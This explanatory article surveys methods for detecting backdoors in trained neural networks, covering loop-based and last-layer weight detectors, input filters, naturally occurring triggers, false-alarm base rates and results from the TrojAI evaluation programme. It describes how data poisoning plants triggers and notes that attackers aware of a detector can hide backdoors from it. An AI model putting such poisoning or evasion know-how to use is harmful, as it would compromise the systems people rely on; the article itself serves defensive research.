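| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D and A | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B and D | 0.10 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the neurons form a chain from A to D. At 0.55, the line between D and A closes the loop. At 0.80, the line between A and C divides the loop into two triangles, both of which the method fills in, so the loop disappears. Its persistence is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. In a loop with high persistence, neighbouring neurons are strongly correlated while neurons on opposite sides are not. Persistent homology, the branch of mathematics used here, describes features of the whole graph that no single correlation would reveal.

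Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits and compared their graphs. Groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds in the backdoored networks, so their neurons were more strongly correlated on average. The most persistent loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 99% level.

In backdoored networks, the most persistent loop often contained a line joining a neuron in an early layer to one in a late layer. Such lines were very rare in the loops of clean networks. Zheng and colleagues compare this line to a reflex arc, in which a signal produces a response without passing through the brain. An early layer can recognise a small local pattern such as a patch, and the prediction depends heavily on whether that pattern is present. A neuron that detects the trigger and a neuron close to the output would therefore tend to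 be active at the same time.

They present this explanation as a hypothesis. A strong correlation between an early and a late neuron shows that both respond to the same images, but not that one drives the other. The comparison also included triggered images, which a buyer would not have. A network whose backdoor is active half the time will probably have different correlations from one without a backdoor.

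### From loops to a detector

To build a practical detector, Zheng and colleagues replaced the triggered images with altered clean ones. They changed one pixel or small patch at a time in a few clean images and ran all the altered copies through the network. The two differences between clean and backdoored networks still appeared.

They also proved that backdoor training can change the loops in a very simple case, where the data form bell-shaped clouds with two possible labels and the networks have two hidden layers of four on-off neurons each. In this case, there is an accurate clean network and an accurate backdoored network whose loops can't be paired up so that all their starting and ending thresholds are within 0.9 of each other. The proof only shows that such a pair of networks exists, so it doesn't rule out a backdoored network with the same loops as a clean one. It also doesn't cover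 large networks trained on images.

A second theorem shows that with enough images, the measured loops come close to those that unlimited data would give. The number of images required grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but halving the error takes four times as many images. The theorem addresses chance variation in the choice of images, but doesn't show that altered clean images produce the same loops as triggered ones.

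The detector summarises each network in 12 numbers, such as the persistence of the longest-lasting loop. A small neural network learns to classify these summaries by training on those of labelled example models, so a buyer without such models cannot use the detector.

In four tests on models that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves, the detector's average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. None of four alternatives exceeded 0.81, including a classifier that used the correlations without the loops. Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage in these tests because each trigger worked on only one source class.

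The results for the first TrojAI round were more mixed. Its models distinguish five artificial traffic signs, and the triggers work on every class.

| Type of network | Loops | Neural Cleanse | Universal litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The last column shows results for a method that learns a set of test images whose outputs distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. The loop detector classified 62% of the DenseNet models correctly, one percentage point less than this method. DenseNet connects each layer directly to later layers in the same block, so strong links between distant layers may be less unusual there. This can't fully explain the low score, because the detector reached 0.93 on DenseNet models trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse ran with its default settings, and its outlier test is unreliable with only five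 labels, so its scores are a weak baseline.

### Why a backdoor changes the last layer

The last layer calculates the score for class i as w_i·f(x) + b_i, where w_i is a list of weights and b_i is the bias. For a triggered image, the target class t has to beat every other class j. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write this condition as

(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

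where Δ is the required margin. The first term is usually negative, because without the trigger the image belongs to another class. The other two terms have to make up the difference.

If the first term is −6 and the required margin is 2, backdoor training has to supply 8 points. If the trigger shifts the latent features by 4 units, the weights need to add 2 points per unit in that direction, compared with 8 points per unit for a shift of 1 unit. A higher bias for the target class also helps, but it raises the target's score on clean images too, so raising it too much would reduce accuracy.

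Training moves the weights and the bias in this direction. Let p be the probability that the network currently assigns to the target label for a triggered image. With learning rate η, one training step on that image adds η(1 − p)f(x̂) to the target's weights and η(1 − p) to its bias. If η is 0.01 and p is 0.1, the step adds 0.009 times the image's latent features to the weights. When p reaches 0.99, it adds only 0.0001 times those features, so most of the change happens before the network has learned the trigger.

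The same rule applies to clean images of any class, so it doesn't guarantee that the target's weights will be unusual. Yu and colleagues examined backdoored models with different networks and triggers. In some models, the target class had clearly larger weights on average. In one ResNet-18 model with a blended trigger, the target's average weight was normal but its bias was the largest of any class. In others, only part of the target's weight distribution was different, such as a longer tail of strongly negative weights. An older detector, DQ, uses only the average weight of each class. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it detected 64% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones.

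### Two detectors that need no images

To handle this variety, Yu and colleagues developed DFBScanner, a detector from May 2026 that combines up to 62 measurements of the last layer. Twelve are basic measurements of each class, including its average weight, the spread of its weights, the length of its weight vector, its bias, and the angle between its weights and those of the other classes. Another 48 come from comparing each basic measurement with its values for the other classes in four ways. The last two combine weights and biases.

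For each combination of network and dataset, DFBScanner uses example models to select the most useful measurements. It averages them into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models. If the patterns differ too much, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

HTell, a detector published the same month by a team with several of the same members, feeds random latent features directly into the network's head (its last layer or last few layers) and averages the probability of each class. It flags the model if any class's average is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues reason that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region of latent space, so random points are more likely to fall into it.

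If every random value lies between 0 and 1, the values average ½, so with a single-layer head, the average score of a class in this test is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. With 512 latent features, increasing every weight of one class by 0.01 raises its average score by about 2.6 points. If ten classes were otherwise tied, the probability of that class would rise from 10% to about 59%. HTell can therefore detect small weight differences if they all go in the same direction, and it measures much the same property as some of DFBScanner's 62 calculations.

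These are the results on each detector's full benchmark.

| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models tested | 4,850 | 4,320 |
| Clean models tested | 426 | 382 |
| Backdoored models detected | 99.03% | 97.22% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 2.11% | 4.19% |
| Average time per model | 12.69 ms | 1.05 ms |
| Example models used for calibration | 570 | 1,024 |

On a smaller set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones (0.95%). Its weakest results were on CIFAR-10, where it detected 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 networks and 66% in a small network with six convolutional layers. The researchers think the change is harder to see in these networks because it is spread over several final layers.

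Neither detector needs images or long calculations, but both need suitable example models. Most of the test models had the same architectures, datasets and attacks as the examples, which makes the task easier than judging an unfamiliar model. DFBScanner did reasonably well when its examples covered only a random half of the attacks. Its detection rates were 88% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on traffic signs. Without any labelled examples, it could also find a few backdoored models in a mostly clean collection by looking for models unlike the rest. The two studies used similar benchmarks, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

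Poisoning also makes the target class larger, which could produce the same signature without any shortcut. Both benchmarks normally poisoned 10% of the training data. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, so relabelling 10% of the images adds about 10,000 to the target class and makes it more than 20 times as large as any other. Training on data this unbalanced tends to raise the large class's bias whether or not there is a trigger.

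Class size cannot explain all the detections, though. HTell found 43 of 48 backdoored CIFAR-10 models when the poisoning rate was 1%, which adds at most 500 images to a class of 5,000. It also found all 64 models made with DFBA, an attack that edits the weights and uses no training data. A more direct test would be to train clean models with one oversized class and see how many the detectors flag.

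### Following one image through the layers

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a filter that checks individual inputs for the trace. It builds on an earlier filter, TED, which follows an image from layer to layer and checks which clean images it resembles at each one. A clean picture of a ship should resemble other ships throughout. A picture of a cat with a trigger for "ship" should resemble cats in the early layers and come to resemble ships in the later ones.

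Suppose the defender has 50 clean reference images, five for each of ten classes, and the network labels a new image "ship". At each layer, TED finds the reference ship closest to the new image and counts how many reference images from other classes are closer. A real ship might give counts of 0, 2, 1 and 0 over four layers, while the cat image with the trigger might give 23, 18, 4 and 0.

TED can fail because it uses only the order of the distances. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an image can be far from every reference image and still have a ship as its closest one. Le and colleagues saw this when they plotted the latent features of a ResNet-18 model with a Trojan backdoor. The triggered images started close to the clean ones, moved away in the middle layers and rejoined them at the end. In the middle layers, many were far from any clean image but still had a ship-like count of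 0, so TED did not detect them. The plots are only approximate, because compressing hundreds of dimensions into two can distort distances.

TED++ therefore also checks the distance itself. At each layer, it uses the spread of the nearby clean images to estimate the radius of a tube around each class. An image outside the tube gets the worst possible count, 50 in this example. A triggered image with the sequence 3, 1, 0, 0 might then become 3, 50, 50, 0. The filter learns the main patterns in the sequences of clean images, reconstructs each new sequence from them, and rejects the image if the error is too large.

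Le and colleagues report almost perfect detection with only five clean images per class, and a ROC-AUC up to 14% higher than that of the next-best filter. With fewer than 100 clean images in total, TED scored below 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

### Is the trace the same thing as the shortcut?

An unusual bias in the last layer can itself create the shortcut. The last layer is a linear classifier, so an image's distance from the target class in latent features depends directly on the gap in scores. If the gap closes by 2 points per unit of distance, raising the target's bias by 1 point brings every clean image half a unit closer. Both DFBScanner and a search for the smallest latent shift could detect this change.

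But a short distance in latent features doesn't guarantee a short distance in pixels. There may be no image that produces the required latent features, or only a heavily altered one. The pixel distance can also be short when the latent distance is long. If the earlier layers amplify a small patch into a large shift in latent features, the trigger works without any unusual weights in the last layer. Yu and colleagues found that attackers who know about HTell can hide working backdoors from it. These attacks cut its detection rate to between 5% and 11% in the harder of two tests, although examining an earlier layer brought the rate back to about 90%.

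The last layer can also look unusual when a backdoor is all-to-all, meaning that the trigger moves each class into a different one, for example cats to dogs and dogs to frogs. The trigger provides a short route from each class to its target, but the routes have no common destination for a search like Neural Cleanse's to find. A variant of HTell that compares a model's whole pattern of responses with that of clean models detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged 8 of 210 clean models. DFBScanner detected all 120 it was tested on.

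On the smaller benchmark of 1,350 backdoored models, HTell detected 99% and Neural Cleanse detected 47%. So in at least half of these models, HTell found a trace in the last layer although Neural Cleanse's pixel search did not single out the target label. Some of these models' triggers probably have no small equivalent in pixels. Others may have one that the search failed to find, as Tao and colleagues showed for WaNet.

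## Why do some clean models show the same anomaly?

Ordinary training often creates a short route into one class, so such a route is not good evidence of a backdoor on its own. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to pictures of other things makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

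### Directions that many images share

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the universal perturbations they found in clean networks to the shape of the decision boundary. Each image has a shortest step that takes it across the boundary. The steps from different images lie largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full input space, which has 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, no single small vector could replace them all. The shared subspace would explain why a perturbation found by searching quite a small set of images also works on new ones.

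Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, added that the boundary is curved. They found directions, common to many images, in which it bends towards the images, so a step that would run alongside a flat boundary can cross this one. They proved that small universal perturbations exist when the boundary curves in this way.

Different networks also share some of these directions. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) cites a perturbation made for VGG-16 that changed the predictions of five other networks at least 56% of the time.

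The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an experiment in which such a perturbation was added to an image. The network's scores for the perturbed image closely followed its scores for the perturbation alone and were largely unrelated to its scores for the clean image. The perturbation was almost invisible, but it dominated the prediction, much as a trigger does. The survey also cites evidence that the directions a network uses to classify accurately also make it vulnerable. If so, it may be difficult to remove the vulnerability without losing accuracy.

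### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

A universal perturbation is only a loose equivalent of a planted trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for closer equivalents. They listed the kinds of change attackers had used as triggers, then searched ordinary models for the same kinds.

By their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor vulnerability if some fixed transformation g sends most inputs to a target label without changing how a person would classify them. A program cannot consult a person at every step, so they replace the last condition with a limit on distance:

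Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts an image into the form in which Φ measures the distance between the original and the changed version, and β is the limit on that distance. For a patch, h leaves the image as it is and Φ counts the changed pixels. For a colour filter, h extracts latent features. The definition does not depend on how the vulnerability arose, so it covers both planted and natural backdoors.

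To find g, they minimise

ℓ(t, f(g(x))) + λ(Φ/β)^b, with b > 1

The second term is a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. If b is 10, (Φ/β)^b is 0.001 at half the limit and 6.2 at 1.2 times the limit. The search can therefore use almost any change within the limit, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises every extra pixel.

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 models presumed clean: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two code-analysis models. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one VGG-16 network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network give the same label to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

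The table gives results averaged over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Each model's results are for its most successful trigger of each kind that worked on all classes.

| Kind of change | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture pasted in | 99.95% |
| Faint change over the whole image | 95.5% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight bending, as in WaNet | 31.5% |

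Tao and colleagues counted a trigger as valid if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. This limit is generous for the first row, because making a picture half airplane arguably changes its content, and they say this result is unsurprising. They say the figure for WaNet is low because lines in real photographs are not twisted the way WaNet twists them, so training gives the network no reason to associate such twists with a class.

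Existing scanners found far fewer natural backdoors in the downloaded models: 24 for Neural Cleanse, 53 for a scanner called ABS, and 65 for the two-curve pixel search described earlier. All of these were patches, so much of the gap comes from the wider range of changes that Tao and colleagues searched for.

Not all of the 315 natural backdoors would cause false alarms. If most of a model's labels have equally small triggers, the anomaly index flags none of them, but a fixed size limit like K-Arm's would still flag the model.

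### Do natural backdoors come from the data?

Tao and colleagues suspected that models pick up the same superficial features from the same training data. To test this, they took eight CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, searched for triggers that worked on three of them, and tried those triggers on the other five. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a change in latent features, moved about half the images to the target class in three of the networks, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

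Architecture and training method had smaller effects. Triggers made for one family of networks generally worked better within that family, although one trigger worked on almost all the networks. Training with smaller batches of images reduced the triggers' success rates by about 20 percentage points, while the number of epochs and the learning rate made little difference.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset's composition is the main cause. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the networks and the training but not the data. All eight models were also convolutional networks, which may share weaknesses regardless of the data they are trained on. A more direct test would be to remove a suspected feature from the training images and see whether the trigger stops working.

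Adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly, did not reliably solve the problem. Among five ImageNet models trained with increasing amounts of it, only the largest amount raised the patch trigger's size well above the limit. That model's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal model.

### Clean models that fool many detectors

The TrojAI team examined whether natural vulnerabilities explained the false alarms in its own competition. For each of the first 12 rounds, it took the best detector from each participating group and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. The list included 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. Some rounds used text models instead of image models.

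In some rounds, the misjudged models had more adversarial training than other clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that TrojAI introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and that false alarms then fell. These findings could both be true if adversarial training makes natural triggers rarer but also changes models in other ways that detectors flag. The TrojAI team did not establish what caused the misjudgements.

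The team then searched for natural triggers directly in the round 11 models, which classify traffic signs. For each model, it optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background. A large background patch almost always worked, probably because it acted as a second sign. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, were much less reliable.

Some small patches worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. In many of these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same label as that trigger. After the team removed such cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. Black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign doesn't explain the effect.

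The team concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but did not appear to distort the programme's results. They were weaker than the planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work almost every time. Tao and colleagues found a more serious problem, with patches that worked on at least 75% of images in every CIFAR-10 model. The two studies used different images and size limits, and the round 11 models had adversarial training of varying strength. The frequency of strong natural triggers therefore seems to depend on the task and the training.

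### Comparing the trigger with the target class

The false alarms that Liu and colleagues studied in round 2 arose because some of the artificial signs differed only in a small central symbol. In one clean model, ABS found a small trigger that looked like the target sign's symbol. Similarly, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contained what looked like a junco's eyes and beak.

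The Ex-Ray method takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks which features it changes. A natural trigger should change the features that normally distinguish the two classes, while a planted trigger should mostly change other features.

Let g(x) be the values in one inner layer and h the rest of the network. For an image v of the source class and an image t of the target class, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M such that exchanging the values inside the mask also exchanges the predictions:

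h((1 − M) ⊙ g(v) + M ⊙ g(t)) = target class

h((1 − M) ⊙ g(t) + M ⊙ g(v)) = source class

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by suppressing features of the source class without adding any from the target class. A search in only one direction can miss such triggers.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes and another, M₂, from source images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the overlap is large enough:

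Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

Here is a made-up example with five neurons and a threshold β of 0.8.

| | Mask values | Overlap with M₁ | Overlap ÷ smaller mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean classes (M₁) | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | | |
| Natural trigger | 1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Planted trigger | 0, 0.2, 0, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Two masks can have the same effect through different neurons because the search for a mask is partly random. Ex-Ray also tests each mask in place of the other, and classifies the trigger as natural if the exchange works on more than 80% of the images.

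Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to two scanners and tested them on TrojAI models with patch triggers. They set a high size limit for ABS so that it would find most planted triggers and many natural ones.

| Scanner and round | Backdoored models caught, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| ABS, round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
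| ABS, round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 → 127 of 252 | 332 → 73 of 552 |

Ex-Ray removed 78 to 91% of the false alarms in these tests, but it also dismissed 15 to 29% of the correct detections. ABS's overall accuracy rose by 17 to 42 percentage points, partly because each test had at least twice as many clean models as backdoored ones.

The method also makes it practical to search for large triggers. In one test, the planted trigger combined an airplane and a car to produce the label "bird". ABS caught all five backdoored models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. With Ex-Ray, ABS still caught all five but flagged only four clean models, because wheels are not among the features that make something look like a bird.

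Ex-Ray's comparison can err in either direction. In one clean model, the source and target signs looked so similar that almost any disturbance turned one into the other. The trigger found in that model did not resemble the features that distinguished the signs, so Ex-Ray treated it as planted. In a backdoored model, the two signs had red and white borders and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray judged it natural. An attacker who knows about the test can also weaken it.

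### Could any test tell them apart?

The red polygon is an accidental case of a problem described by Khaddaj and colleagues. Without further assumptions, they argue, a backdoor planted in the training data can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs there naturally. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Every altered picture still showed a correctly labeled cat, and someone could have collected similar pictures by chance.

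If an attacker and an innocent photographer produce identical sets of pictures, training on either set in the same way gives the same model, so examining the pictures or the model can't reveal who made the pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples like the hats and the tennis ball and do not give a formal proof, but the conclusion is hard to avoid if attackers may use any trigger.

A detector can still work if it assumes something about the attack or the data. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small. Other defences assume that triggered images form a separate group in latent space, or that training on those images doesn't help the model classify clean ones. Each of these assumptions fails for some attacks.

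Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature φ as anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g_φ(k) be a model's average margin for the training label on images with the feature, if its training set contains exactly k other images that have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

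s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

They assume that if p training images contain the trigger, then at some fixed fraction of p, the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in p images. They reason that the trigger has little effect when the model is trained on none of the poisoned images and a large effect when it is trained on all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between.

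But the trigger's strength can be small at the chosen point. Suppose 500 poisoned images raise the margin from −6 to 6, an average of 0.024 per image. If the first 100 images produce the whole rise, the strength at 250 is zero. Something similar happened in one of the eight experiments, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Models trained on random halves of the data had already learned the trigger fully, and its measured strength was close to zero. Using random samples of 30% instead raised the ROC-AUC for identifying poisoned images by strength from 0.609 to 0.993.

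The method trains 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how much each training image affects the predictions for every other image. It then looks for a group of images that strongly support each other's predictions, removes the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the data, and trains a new model. In all eight experiments, the new model classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

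This helps someone who has the training data and suspects an attack, but it doesn't show whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, and argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and that there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

### Ten backdoors among a thousand models

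Even a low false-alarm rate matters if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged models (8.3%) have a backdoor. On a test set of 500 backdoored and 500 clean models, the same detector would flag 450 of the backdoored models and 50 of the clean ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. Many benchmarks have this balance or an even higher proportion of backdoored models.

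A pass is more informative here than an alarm. It lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, while an alarm raises it to only 8.3%.

Filtering out natural triggers can prevent many false alarms. In round 2, ABS alone caught 92% of backdoored models and flagged 39% of clean ones. Adding the Ex-Ray filter lowered those rates to 72% and 3.4%. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors, the filter would raise the share of correct alarms from about 2% to about 17%, but the scanner would miss about three backdoors instead of one.

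A second detector could also check the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 10 of the 99 flagged clean models and 8 of the 9 flagged backdoored ones, so nearly half of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But the 126 clean TrojAI models that at least half of the best detectors wrongly flagged suggest that a natural backdoor can mislead both detectors for the same reason. A second trigger search may therefore add little, and a detector that measures something else would be a better choice.

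### Is a natural backdoor a false alarm?

Liu and colleagues count a flagged natural backdoor as a false alarm because no attacker planted the trigger. They argue that a model's creators are not to blame for weaknesses that arise because two classes are similar, and that users can keep using such a model with care but should not use one with a planted backdoor. The 23 extra labels that Neural Cleanse flagged in the YouTube face model would count as errors by this standard.

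Tao and colleagues regard natural backdoors as just as dangerous as injected ones, because an attacker could exploit either. An attacker who has the model and a few images can find a natural trigger without access to the training data. Because natural triggers often work on other models trained on the same data, the attacker may not need the model either. The TrojAI team gives the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school.

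The seriousness of the weakness depends on how large the trigger is, how often it works, and who can use it. A patch that covers 1% of a picture and works on 94% of images is a practical attack, while a trigger that replaces half the picture is a minor finding. Anyone may find a natural trigger, but an attacker can keep a planted one secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone who holds a secret key.

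Natural backdoors may also be harder to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers they had found. The smallest working trigger grew from 19 to 97 pixels on average in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Tao and colleagues had some success with a method that keeps generating new triggers during retraining. In one model, it cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. However, pasting in half of another picture still worked every time.

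What a buyer should do after an alarm depends on whether the backdoor was planted or natural. Getting a model from a trustworthy supplier solves the problem if the backdoor was planted, but a replacement trained on the same data may well have the same natural backdoor.

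## How do detectors perform on hidden test models, and where do they fail?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from developers who tested their detectors on models they had trained themselves or already knew to be clean or backdoored. Even honest developers in this position tend to adjust thresholds and settings until the results look good. TrojAI made this harder by running detectors on models their developers had never seen. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, therefore gives stronger evidence than most papers about how a detector would perform on an unfamiliar model.

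### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task and collection of models, about half of them backdoored. A team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided each collection into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models were backdoored, so that researchers could build and calibrate their detectors. It kept the test and holdout sets secret. The test set determined the official scores, and the holdout set was used to check whether anyone had fitted a detector to the test set by submitting many versions and watching the scores.

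Researchers submitted each detector as a sealed software package, at most about once every 12 hours, and NIST ran it offline on its own computers. The detector had to work without human help, because a researcher who could watch a model's responses might solve the case by hand. To receive an official score, it also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of similar models.

The programme produced 19,264 models, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. The first rounds used artificial pictures of traffic signs. Later rounds used object detectors (models that find and label several objects in one picture), agents that move around a simulated grid, classifiers of malware and network traffic, and language models. The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to 121 in the object-detection round of February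 2023.

The triggers also became more varied. One model could have up to four, each with its own source and target class. To make a trigger work on only one class, the NIST team also pasted it on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of patch and sign. In an object detector, a trigger could relabel an object, move the box around it, add a box where there was nothing, or remove the object from the results.

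### How well did trigger inversion do?

These are the ROC-AUC scores for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds, for the three teams that Reese and colleagues list.

| Round | Test models | Purdue University | Indiana University Bloomington | SRI International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
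| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | – | 0.86 |

The best of these teams scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the first four rounds. At 0.91, the detector ranks about one in eleven pairs of a backdoored and a clean model in the wrong order. The weakest team used the same general approach but was doing little better than guessing by February 2021, so the details of the search matter a lot. Its detector was also badly calibrated, with a cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020, whereas a detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69.

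Purdue's team developed K-Arm and Ex-Ray. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, searches each model for several different triggers, which helps when the target label is unknown. It uses persistent homology to penalise triggers that are broken into separate pieces. A small neural network then classifies the model as clean or backdoored from the triggers' shapes, colours and success rates. This network is trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, so trigger inversion can also depend on example models. The network's accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

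Object detectors needed a faster search because a trigger can affect any of the many boxes in a picture. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's method, ODSCAN, first tries for a few steps to change every box to the suspected label, then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, whose shape the search can adjust. Purdue scored 0.96 on object detectors in August 2022 and 0.93 in February 2023, when the next-best team was far behind.

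The weakest result outside image classification was 0.71, for network traffic in February 2024. The models in that round classified traffic as harmless or as coming from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They treated the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28-pixel image. The attacker added a trigger to some harmless examples without changing their labels, so that the model would associate it with harmless traffic. The trigger was harder to find because there were only two classes and it could consist of scattered bytes instead of a patch. However, the test set had only 48 models. If half of them had backdoors, the usual margin of error for this score is about 0.15 in either direction.

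These scores probably overstate how well trigger inversion works. They cover the 17 rounds in which, according to Reese and colleagues, the method achieved acceptable results. They also include two perfect scores for simulated agents. In those rounds, SRI's method measured how strongly each part of the agent's view influenced its next action, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger.

### Is it enough to read the weights?

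Weight analysis is much simpler. A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, and trained a standard classifier to recognise patterns typical of backdoored models. Another method used the individual weights as inputs to a linear classifier. The table compares the better of these two methods with the best listed result for trigger inversion.

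| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The teams reported these figures in separate chapters, so the test conditions may differ somewhat, but neither approach is consistently better. Weight analysis did better on traffic signs in 2022 but much worse on object detectors in 2023, where all seven versions of the linear classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The Berkeley team's detector usually took between 9 and 50 minutes for a whole round, but it took 34 hours for the object detectors because it computed many more features for each model.

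Weight analysis has an advantage if all the models started from the same public network, as many of TrojAI's later models did. The detector can subtract the original weights, which leaves only the changes made by further training. In August 2022, this subtraction raised the linear classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.96.

The comparison is harder if each model started from its own random weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so the 500th weight in one network has no particular relation to the 500th in another. One solution is to sort the weights in each layer by size, which discards their positions but keeps their distribution. For models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer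 trained on traffic signs. But for TrojAI's ResNet models from September 2022, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, since the positions there contained useful information.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis gets worse as models get larger, because detection accuracy fell with network size when the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed. They suggest that a large network has more spare capacity, so training can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. For example, suppose a backdoor has to add 8 points to a score, and each weight it changes multiplies an input of 1. Spreading the increase equally over 40 weights requires changing each by 0.2, but spreading it over 40,000 requires changing each by only 0.0002, which is easily lost in the normal variation between weights. A detector such as HTell can still pick up these changes if they all go in the same direction.

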